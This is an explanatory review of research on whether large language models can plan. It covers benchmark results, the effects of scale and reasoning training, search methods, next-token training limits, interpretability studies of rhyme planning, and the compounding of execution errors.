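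DeepSeek-R1 could usually work out what the misleading names stood for when asked, but often didn't do so otherwise. It solved most tasks after translating them back into sensible words. GPT-4 in 2023 couldn't combine these two skills even when given the key. Obadinma and Zhu did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its 231 disguised tasks used meaningless names, so how it would handle misleading ones is unknown.

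Task size also affects these comparisons. Some LLMs could plan from the rules alone before reasoning models, but seemingly only on small tasks. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model without reasoning training, 40 Blocksworld tasks that needed at most ten steps. It solved 67.5% with the original names and 40% when every name was meaningless. GPT-4.1 solved 20 of the 360 tasks under their ordinary names and none under random ones, but that result alone would overstate how much models without reasoning training depend on meaningful names.

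### From zero to 205

In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, newer generations of models solved many more of the 360 tasks. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 only four months apart, in April and August 2025. Google's models improved too, from 161 tasks for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 233 for Gemini 3 Pro and 245 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI's o1 Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2024) tested GPT-4, o1-mini and o1-preview on six domains, with about ten tasks in each. On Tyreworld, which involves changing a car's wheels, GPT-4 solved one task in ten and o1-preview solved all of them. None of the three models solved any task in Floortile, Termes (robots build structures out of blocks) or Barman (a two-handed robot mixes drinks under strict rules about clean glasses).

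Even where scores stayed the same, the kinds of failure had changed. In Floortile, nine of GPT-4's ten plans broke a rule, for example by taking an action not allowed at that point, while only three of o1-preview's ten did. Its other seven mostly followed the rules but never reached the goal. Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved 25 of 45 Floortile tasks, more than any of the classical planners. The samples from 2024 are tiny and the tasks differ, but it makes sense that rule-following improved first, because a model has to apply the rules reliably before it can search among the moves they allow.

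The GPT series shows that language models can solve such tasks, but it shows little about why the later ones can. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, and it also changed the training between them. GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.1, is a reasoning model. Corrêa and colleagues think the jump is probably due to training for reasoning, and the short interval between the releases fits that view, but the comparison can't separate the effect of training from everything else that changed. All three of Google's models were already reasoning models, so their gain from 161 to 245 must have come from something other than the introduction of reasoning training.

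The study includes DeepSeek's R1 but not V3, the model of the same size that DeepSeek trained further to make R1. Running both on the 360 tasks would have allowed a cleaner comparison, because the number of parameters would have stayed constant.

There are few results for models released later in 2026, and they come from different tests, so their scores can't be compared with those above. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Flash, asked to reason step by step and write the plan itself, solved 74.5% of a set of planning tasks described in ordinary language. This suggests that fairly reliable planning on benchmark tasks has spread beyond the two or three most expensive models.

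### Parameters, training and tokens

People who say that planning "came with scale" may mean that models have more parameters, that developers trained them to reason, or that models now write far more tokens before answering. Developers usually increase all three together. A few smaller studies have come closer to varying them one at a time.

The effect of extra reasoning tokens is the easiest to isolate, because some models let the user turn written reasoning on or off. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models on 93 PDDL tasks from five domains. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 58.1% of them with its thinking mode off and 63.4% with it on, a difference of five tasks. The average time per plan rose from 29 seconds to 113. The model was the same, so the gain came from the extra text alone. The comparison probably understates the effect of written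 reasoning, because the prompt asked every model to outline its strategy and justify each action, so Claude wrote some reasoning even with thinking mode off.

The gap was larger between Google's Gemini 2 Flash, at 23.7%, and its Thinking variant, at 35.5%. Google designed the Thinking variant specifically for reasoning, so the gap reflects a change in training as well as longer answers. Both models sometimes failed because they reached their output limit before finishing a plan.

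More tokens do not bring steady gains. *PACE* (2026) varied the number of thinking tokens allowed to a model that planned for a simulated robot, from 30 to 2,400, with 100 trials at each of ten settings. Success was 8–10% at 300 to 600 tokens and 14% at 2,400, with unexplained dips at 450 and 900. The researchers fitted a curve of diminishing returns, in which the success rate for a budget of b tokens is

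SR(b) = SR_max × (1 − e^(−λb))

with SR_max at about 14–16% and λ at about 0.001. On that curve, each further 1,000 tokens closes about 63% of the gap that remains below the ceiling. The trials are too few to trust the exact shape, but a ceiling of around 15% implies that this model lacked something that no amount of extra writing would supply.

Some tasks don't need the extra writing. *DIRECT* (2026) found that thinking raised the average score on a separate set of robot-planning tasks, but on 44% of them a model without it did at least as well and was far faster.

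Models also vary how much of their token limit they use. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size. It found that the models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then wrote less, even though they were well below their limits. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, wrote much more on the disguised tasks of Corrêa and colleagues than on the same tasks under their ordinary names, and sometimes used its whole limit of 65,536 tokens. Later training may have made models more likely to keep working on a hard problem.

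That makes the effects of training and tokens hard to separate even in principle. A model without reasoning training can be told to think for longer, but it may not use the extra tokens well. Size alone doesn't make up for this. Llama 405B Instruct, a very large model without reasoning training, was among the weakest in the test by Goebel and Zips, where only 13.9% of the actions in its plans could be carried out, compared with 55.9% for a smaller Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output.

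Training on planning problems is not enough by itself either. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in different ways. One version learned from 40,000 tasks with solutions, drawn from ten domains, and then solved 82.9% of new tasks from those domains. Another had a shorter round of the same training, followed by training on rewards from VAL, which gave 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan whose steps all worked but missed the goal, and −0.1 for a plan with an impossible step. This version solved about 80%.

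Both versions then failed all 500 tasks from two domains that were not in the training data. Their plans mostly obeyed the new domains' rules but looped or wandered without getting closer to the goal.

The result fits Kambhampati's view that fine-tuning only adds to memory. It also counts against the idea that reward from a checker is enough to explain what reasoning models can do. But the experiment differs from frontier training in ways that could matter. The model was small, trained on only ten domains, and wrote its plans without reasoning first. Frontier developers train much larger models on many kinds of problem, including mathematics and programming, and reward long reasoning that ends in a correct answer. Gemini's scores in the four domains it didn't recognise suggest that some of what this training teaches does transfer to unfamiliar domains.

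### What size improves

Parameter count has effects of its own, though not always on planning in the sense used here. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested whether Qwen-3 models of different sizes wrote "a" or "an" correctly before a noun they had yet to write. The smallest always chose "a", and the 14-billion-parameter model got most of the "an" cases right. The larger models were evidently preparing a word in advance, which falls far short of arranging actions to reach a goal.

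*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled study of how model size affects planning itself. It tested Qwen3.5 models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, along with several of Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite models. Each model answered 1,040 questions about planning tasks, first directly and then with its thinking mode on. Most also answered inside an agent scaffold where they could keep notes in files. The questions covered parts of planning, such as which actions are possible now, what state an action leads to, whether a fact could ever become true, and which facts every valid plan must make true at some point.

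The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing to find out whether one underlying ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities explained it better. In their model, the probability that test-taker i answers question j correctly is

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the test-taker's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty on each, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other.

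The first ability concerns single steps, such as whether an action is allowed and what it changes. The second concerns the whole space of possible states, including which ones can be reached from the current state. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the two abilities.

| Change | Single steps | Whole space of states |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
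| Thinking mode, compared with direct answers | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Notes in files, compared with direct answers | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Huang and colleagues warn that these figures are pooled across different model families and are not causal estimates, but the contrast is large. When the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model a complete list of the reachable states, its accuracy on questions about reachable facts rose from 56.9% to 70%, so some of its errors came from being unable to produce such a list itself.

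If the same held for the strongest models, their gains would come mostly from making fewer mistakes at each step. That would fit the progress on Floortile, where rule-breaking fell before success rose. But the largest model in the study is far smaller than a frontier model, and Huang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The scores by domain are also inconclusive. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks than Scorpion Maidu in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so a planner has to identify which states still lead to the goal. It solved nine fewer in Miconic, where an elevator can always go back.

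## The case that step-by-step generation is short-sighted

In Sokoban, pushing a box closer to its target can look like progress even when it traps the box in a corner. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that language-model agents are prone to this kind of mistake because an agent that reasons step by step takes whichever action looks best at the moment, and so commits early to paths it cannot leave. Wang, Wu and colleagues attribute this to how the agent chooses actions, so they do not expect better reasoning at each step to fix it.

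### Three doors

Wang and colleagues represent an agent's judgement as a local score û(s, a), a number for how promising action a looks in state s. An agent that always takes the action with the highest score follows a greedy policy:

π_greedy(s) = argmax_a û(s, a)

They count chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, as greedy in this sense.

Suppose an agent has two moves. It goes through one of three doors and then opens the box behind it.

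| Door | Local score | Reward for going through | Reward for opening the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.4 | 0 | 10 |

A greedy agent goes left and earns nothing. The paper's proposition about greedy choice generalises this to any score that ranks one action above another. For any M, however large, there is an environment in which the greedy agent earns 0 and the best possible agent earns at least M. The proof is essentially the table without the middle door. The greedy agent would still go left if the right-hand box held a million instead of 10.

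Beam search is a common way to hedge against a bad first choice. It keeps the B partial plans with the highest total scores so far,

S_t = û(s₀, a₀) + … + û(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

and drops the rest. With B = 2, it keeps the left and middle doors and drops the right one before it has seen any reward. A beam of three would save the right door here, but adding another attractive door would defeat it again. Wang and colleagues prove that for every B there is an environment in which beam search drops the only good plan after one move.

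Their remaining proposition concerns lookahead. An agent that simulates each door and the move after it calculates total rewards of 0 for the left door, 0 for the middle and 10 for the right. One step of lookahead can therefore find the best plan where a greedy agent earns nothing.

The "one step" in that proof covers two rewards, one for the door and one for the box. The paper's appendix counts differently. There, lookahead of depth k adds up only k rewards, so a depth of 1 would give every door a value of 0, and the agent would fall back on the local score and go left. Lookahead that stops just short of the reward is no better than none. The appendix shows that in the worst case, over a task of H moves, an agent with lookahead of depth k loses at least

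R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest reward for a single move and the brackets mean rounding down. With 13 moves, a depth of 3 and rewards of 10, the loss is 30. A bad push in Sokoban may do its damage dozens of moves later, so a short, fixed lookahead would often miss it.

### FLARE and its results

Wang and colleagues built a planning method, FLARE, that adds lookahead to an existing agent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs, and works as follows before each move:

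1. The language model proposes up to eight actions from the current state.
2. FLARE simulates a route up to three moves deep. At each branch it picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)), where Q is the action's average result so far, N counts visits and c is 1.4. The first term favours actions that have done well, and the second favours those it has seldom tried.
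3. The language model scores the whole simulated route by comparing it with others. If a very similar route is already in memory, FLARE reuses that score.
4. FLARE passes the score back to every action on the route and updates their averages.
5. After 16 simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average. It then repeats the process from the new state.

In the main experiments, an agent answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link connects two things. To find where a film's director studied, for instance, it moves from the film to the director and then to the university. The researchers gave the agent a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a correct route, so a wrong answer could not come from missing facts. They tested LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, each inside two existing agent frameworks.

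The table's three accuracy columns are averages over all eight combinations. A "trap" is a first move that scores well locally but leads to a much worse outcome than another available move would.

| Way of choosing | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Took a trap at the first move | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step (greedy) | 59.8% | 78.2% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 81.8% | 79.0% | 71.9% | 11.4% |
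| Two-move lookahead | 66.5% | 84.7% | 81.6% | 23.6% | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 89.9% | 87.8% | 17.8% | 29.7% |

FLARE came first on all three sets of questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o choosing greedily in five of six comparisons and nearly tied it in the sixth (58.1% to 58.2%). The same language model proposed the actions and scored the routes, so evidently it could often recognise a bad route once it was laid out.

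The trap figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers identified traps partly by their high local scores. An agent that follows those scores was bound to take many of them. Beam search took even more traps than greedy choice and still answered more questions correctly. Forcing the first move was a better test. After a correct first move, all the strategies did equally well, and after a trap, they all failed. This supports the claim that the early choice causes the failures, but it also means that greedy choice was adequate from the second move on.

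The tasks are also short. WebQSP questions mostly need one or two moves and CWQ questions two to four, whereas reasoning models tested by Corrêa and colleagues wrote some valid plans with hundreds of steps. All four models date from 2024, and none is a reasoning model.

Another experiment used ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks in which some plausible actions lead to dead ends. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 61.3% of tasks when it reasoned and acted one step at a time, and on 77.8% with FLARE. The paper's comparison also includes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and developers reinforce what succeeds. When that agent thought before acting, it reached 77.4% without a search program. The 0.4-point gap amounts to less than one of the 200 tasks tested. Wang and colleagues describe such training as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters.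 They object that the agent cannot revise its early choices while it runs, but on these tasks that limitation made almost no difference to its success rate.

### LeCun's argument for world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues more broadly that an intelligent system needs a world model, which predicts how an action will change a situation. In an interview with Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, he describes reasoning as a search through such a model and says language models cannot do this because they don't have one. His proposed system would work roughly like FLARE, but with learned predictions instead of known rules.

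The predictions need not be detailed. LeCun's proposed design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), learns an abstract description of a scene and predicts how that description will change. It leaves out unpredictable details, such as the exact value of every pixel in the next frame of a video. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI Labs. According to Brown University (2026), the company has raised over $1 billion.

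LeCun restated the case in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he granted that next-word prediction does very well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but argued that most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language. He pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), another report of the talk, adds that he compared AI that proves theorems with robots that struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training.

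These physical examples are good evidence that success with text does not carry over easily to kitchens and roads, but they have less bearing on planning in general. In a blocks task written in PDDL, the prompt states exactly what each action changes, so a model needs to apply the stated rules and compare the results, without having learned any physics.

*From Tokens to States* (2026) disputes the premise that language models have no world model. It argues that LeCun confuses a model's output, which consists of tokens, with its internal state, which may represent much more. For example, OthelloGPT was trained on lists of moves from Othello games, and its internal activity encodes the position of the pieces. This answers the claim that such models represent only words. However, a model can keep track of the current board without considering future ones, so the example does not establish that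 OthelloGPT searches.

A language model can also be part of an explicit search. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Reasoning via Planning, in which one language model both proposes actions and predicts the resulting states in words, while a tree search explores the options. With this method, the fairly small LLaMA-33B produced better plans than GPT-4 did with ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. The survey also notes that verbal descriptions lose fine spatial detail and continuous motion. For example, "The cup is on the tray" is enough detail to plan a delivery but not to carry the tray without spilling.

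### When the score already includes the future

The propositions about greedy choice depend on the local score being a poor guide. A better guide is the total reward that follows from an action if the agent does as well as possible afterwards. Researchers write it as Q*:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + max_a′ Q*(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is any action available there. For the three doors, Q* is 0, 0 and 10, so an agent that greedily follows Q* goes right. Such an agent is optimal in general, because each choice keeps the highest achievable total reward available. An agent can therefore choose one step at a time and still plan perfectly, if the scores are correct.

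Wang and colleagues say they do not assume that the score reflects future reward. They prove that a score can lead an agent badly astray if it ignores the future, but they don't prove that a language model's preferences ignore the future.

The proof is also limited because it fixes the score before constructing an environment to defeat it. A language model usually reads a description of the task before it chooses anything, so its preferences can vary with the environment. If a notice by the doors mentioned a prize on the right, a model that read it could rank the right door highest. The proof covers that case only if the model fails to use the notice, and only experiments can show whether it does.

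Next-word prediction does not rule out such far-sighted preferences in principle. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of any sequence is the product of the chances of each token given those before it:

P(r₁, r₂, …) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × …

If the sequences were all optimal plans, the correct probability for the first action would already account for everything that had to follow. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) mentions that one way to get a model that assigns such probabilities is to train a fast step-by-step generator to imitate a slower system that judges whole sequences.

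A reasoning model can instead write, before choosing a door, that the left one leads to an empty box and the right one to 10, and then go right. It still produces this text one token at a time, but writing about a door does not commit it to going through, and the simulated outcomes it has written can influence its choice. *From Tokens to States* similarly describes written reasoning as a way to extend how far ahead a model plans without changing its architecture.

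Corrêa and colleagues' results are evidence against a general claim that step-by-step generation cannot plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro performed about as well as the classical planners without using a search program. It even solved some Sokoban tasks, in which greedy pushes often make the puzzle unsolvable. It solved fewer of these than the planners did, so irreversible choices may remain a relative weakness. Wang and colleagues' argument applies best to agents that write little or no reasoning before acting.

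### How training can discourage looking ahead

Ordinary training might not teach a next-token predictor to produce good plans, even if the model could represent them. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* with a simple path-finding task. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model must write the path that ends at a given goal. The prompt lists the links in random order.

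For example, suppose two paths leave point 7. One runs 7, 12, 40, 31 and the other runs 7, 55, 8, 23. If the goal is 23, the answer is 7, 55, 8, 23. The only difficult token is 55, because both paths look alike at the start. It is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, from 23 to 8 to 55.

During standard training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token while seeing the correct answer up to that point. When it has to predict 8, it can already see 55, so it only needs to find the link from 55 in the prompt and copy the other end. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat. The model can predict almost every token this way without planning. Only the first choice still requires working backwards, and a single token gives very little guidance about a procedure with several steps. If each of l steps has |C| possible operations, the model may have to search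 about |C|^l combinations, and it gets no credit for a partly correct one.

They trained three models on up to 200,000 examples: a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models), the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different design. All three fitted the training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, which gives about 20% accuracy with five paths. The models had learned to follow links but not to choose a path. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

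Two changes to the training support this explanation. When the models learned to write the path backwards from the goal, even those trained from scratch solved the task. The second change hid the correct answer during training, so the models had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This was usually too hard, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to plan the path correctly. The architecture could therefore represent a solution that standard training had failed to find. The failure also differs from the gradual build-up of small errors in a long answer, because the first step is already wrong.

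The result is less absolute than it first appeared. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used the same kind of graph but asked only for the difficult first step, so the model had to do all the planning internally. They varied the length of the paths, which changed how many internal steps a correct answer needs.

| Model | Most steps planned internally |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch (1.6 million parameters) | 3 |
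| Qwen 3-32B, further trained on the task | 5 |
| GPT-4o, further trained on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples, with written reasoning off | 7 |

A model counted as planning at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance, so these figures overstate how far ahead the models can plan reliably. The small transformer managed three steps, so next-token training does not fail completely. But GPT-4o, a far larger model, managed only two more. Larger models handled many branches better than long ones.

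The difficulty seems to lie mostly in discovering the method. Models trained on five-step problems could often solve problems of up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps taught models nothing. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long paths. When they trained models to write out the backward search, 20-step problems became easy after only 20 training updates.

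Much of the short-sightedness therefore disappears when a model can write down its intermediate steps. If a developer switches off reasoning to save time, the agent has to rely on the few steps it can manage internally. Star-shaped graphs are an extreme test, however, because the only way to find the right path is to trace it, while most practical tasks give some hints. Xu and colleagues see a safety benefit in this limit on internal planning, since a model that must write out a complicated plan gives a human or automated monitor a chance to read it.

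Changing what the model predicts can help too. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained models to pause at selected points and feed their internal states back into themselves for several rounds, predicting one more future token each round. These models did substantially better than standard ones on mazes, Sudoku and a logic task, which is further evidence that the usual training objective contributes to the problem.

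### Foresight inside models

Researchers can also look for planning in a model's internal activity. The best-known example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, although Anthropic says they had guessed that Claude wrote such lines word by word without much forethought. When they altered that representation, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

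That intervention matters because finding a future word in a model's activity does not prove that the model is planning. A program that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is predictable even though it doesn't plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* therefore sets two conditions. The internal representation must cause the later word, which the paper calls forward planning, and it must shape the words leading up to that word so that they fit it, which the paper calls backward planning. Claude met both conditions with its couplet.

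*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found much less backward planning in the open Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The researchers had the models complete rhyming couplets and altered the internal features that represented the rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which suggests some forward planning. But the words leading up to it were no better suited to the new rhyme than the original words. In most couplets, the model seemed to start the line without a rhyme in place and retrieve the sound from the earlier text only near the end, when a rhyme was due. A few features did prepare short phrases, such as "in the night", and such features were more common in larger models.

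Other studies also found that this kind of foresight grows with model size. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal state at the line break, and compared them with classifiers that used its state one token later. In Google's Gemma-3 family, the accuracy advantage at the line break rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. These figures measure the information present at the line break, and the model may not use all of it. *What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning for rhymes and answers even in the smallest models it tested, though the signs were weaker there. It also showed that adjusting a model's internal activity could change the planned rhyme.

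The rhyme studies and the path-finding study seem to disagree about the effect of model size because they measure different abilities. To plan a rhyme, a model picks one suitable word in advance and writes towards it, and it has seen many rhymes in training. To find a path, it has to work out a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Larger models are clearly better at planning for a future word, but the number of dependent steps they can work through internally has grown slowly. Huang and colleagues found a similar contrast between single steps and the whole space of states.

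*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, an online discussion of the Anthropic work, explains how training on the next word can produce foresight. Looking ahead makes the next word easier to predict, so training rewards it. To begin the answer "An astronomer" correctly, for example, a model must already have selected the noun, as in the Qwen-3 test of "a" and "an".

The reward is weak, though, because a model that wrongly predicts "A" during teacher forcing is immediately given the correct "An" and never has to continue from its mistake. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because a bad early choice makes the rest of that output worse. This is still a hypothesis, but it would help explain why the trained agent in ALFWorld could do nearly as well as FLARE without an external search.

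## The case that models fail at execution, not planning

Short-sighted choices are one explanation for why language models fail at long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) offer another in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They suggest that a model often has the right plan but makes mistakes while carrying it out. Their example is an agent that books flights. Its plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and then choose based on cost and travel time. Each step is easy, but an agent that compares 40 flights has to make more than a hundred such checks, and one misread baggage rule can lead to the wrong booking.

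### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p. Sinha and colleagues make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that p stays the same throughout the task, whatever happened at earlier steps. The second is that the model never corrects a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find the length at which the model succeeds with probability s, set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

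H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task without an error. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. At 90%, its chance falls below 50% after six steps.

When p is close to 1, the formula for even odds is roughly H = ln(2) / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75% can complete tasks of 69, 138 and then 277 steps, even though a test of single steps makes it seem to be running out of room to improve. That impression is the "illusion" in the paper's title. Sinha and colleagues use this to show that the steady doubling of task lengths that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in early 2025 is compatible with ever smaller gains in accuracy per step.

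LeCun had used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that models that generate one token at a time were doomed. The arithmetic is the same, but the conclusion it supports depends on how high p is and whether the assumptions hold.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested execution alone by designing a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words serve as the plan, because they specify what to look up and when. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after the first turn is 57. If the next turn brings "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the total falls to −39.

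The researchers first gave seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models one word per turn, without letting them write out any working. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. A constant accuracy of 95.5% per turn would produce about that result, and Qwen3-32B started well above 95.5%, so its accuracy fell over later turns.

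Larger models lasted for more turns. They had no advantage in knowledge, since the dictionary was in the prompt, and most of the smaller models could also do a single step almost perfectly. Size therefore seems to improve reliability itself, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that larger models gained mainly on single steps.

When the researchers tested lookups and additions separately, with no running total to keep, the models did both almost perfectly over many turns. Accuracy fell slowly when a model had to keep a running total of numbers it was given directly, and faster when it also had to look the numbers up.

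### When earlier errors lead to later ones

The models also became less accurate as the task went on, contrary to the formula's first assumption. One possible reason is that models handle long texts less well. Another is that a model's own mistakes stay in the conversation and make new ones more likely, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

To tell these apart, they rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not automatically make later answers count as wrong. With an entirely correct history, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, while very large ones such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 stayed nearly perfect. Increasing model size could therefore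 solve the problem of length. But planted errors lowered accuracy even in the largest models, and more errors lowered it further.

A likely explanation is that training on next-word prediction teaches a model to continue the patterns in a text, and the most natural continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, so there is no reason to expect greater size to help.

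Reasoning training did help. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This might be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over likely continuations, or because the software deletes the working from earlier turns, so the model tackles each turn afresh. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but cutting old turns from the history also helped a model without reasoning training, which is some evidence for the second. Cutting old turns suits a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but would be risky in a task that depends on something said fifty turns ago. Telling models to recheck their totals was less successful, and the Qwen3 thinking models made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

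Sinha and colleagues then measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The results date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, no written working | 6 at most |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

The formula gives an uncorrected error rate of about one in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. But a model can add numbers in any order, so not every step has to wait for the one before it. The researchers therefore repeated the test with small matrices to multiply, where order matters. Models that answered directly could not multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again let models complete considerably longer sequences.

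### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known argument that models fail at long tasks because their reasoning fails. The researchers chose four puzzles whose size they could adjust and wrote simulators that checked every move. Each model had 25 attempts at each size. On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat their reasoning counterparts. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones.

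Most of the argument has been about Tower of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another. Only one disk may move at a time, and it may never rest on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so five disks need 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight.

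The ten-disk puzzle takes 1,023 moves, so a model needs about 99.93% accuracy on each move to have an even chance of finishing. The Apple team reports that with ten disks, the first wrong move usually came within about the first 100. If half of all attempts had failed by move 100, accuracy on each move would be 99.3%, and the chance of completing all 1,023 moves would be about one in 1,200. A small, steady error rate is therefore enough to produce a sudden collapse as disks are added, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

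The Apple team also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. The team concluded that reasoning models are poor at following logical steps. Sinha and colleagues see the same failures as evidence that the models had the right plan but could not execute it. The two groups agree on much of what happened and differ mainly over whether to call it a failure of reasoning.

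The formula does not fit all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made an error before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with 10. If step accuracy were constant, the number of disks would not affect when the first error came. Perhaps a taller stack is harder to keep track of.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct. Lawsen admits to having run few trials, and credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Even so, the result is good evidence that the models knew how to solve the puzzle. It is weaker evidence that they can plan, because the program is a standard exercise and, as the Apple team points out, probably appears in their training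 data.

Lawsen also blamed output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a model that can write 64,000 tokens has room for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. But the failures began at around eight disks, where the solution takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepted this and suggested that models cut their answers short to avoid tedious lists. Some did, but that doesn't explain the wrong moves the Apple team found partway through.

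Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in a replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed at about eight disks, so the length of a single answer was not the main problem. Compounding errors could still be the main problem, since splitting up a list of moves does not make each move more accurate. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal, which looks more like a lack of direction than a mistake in execution.

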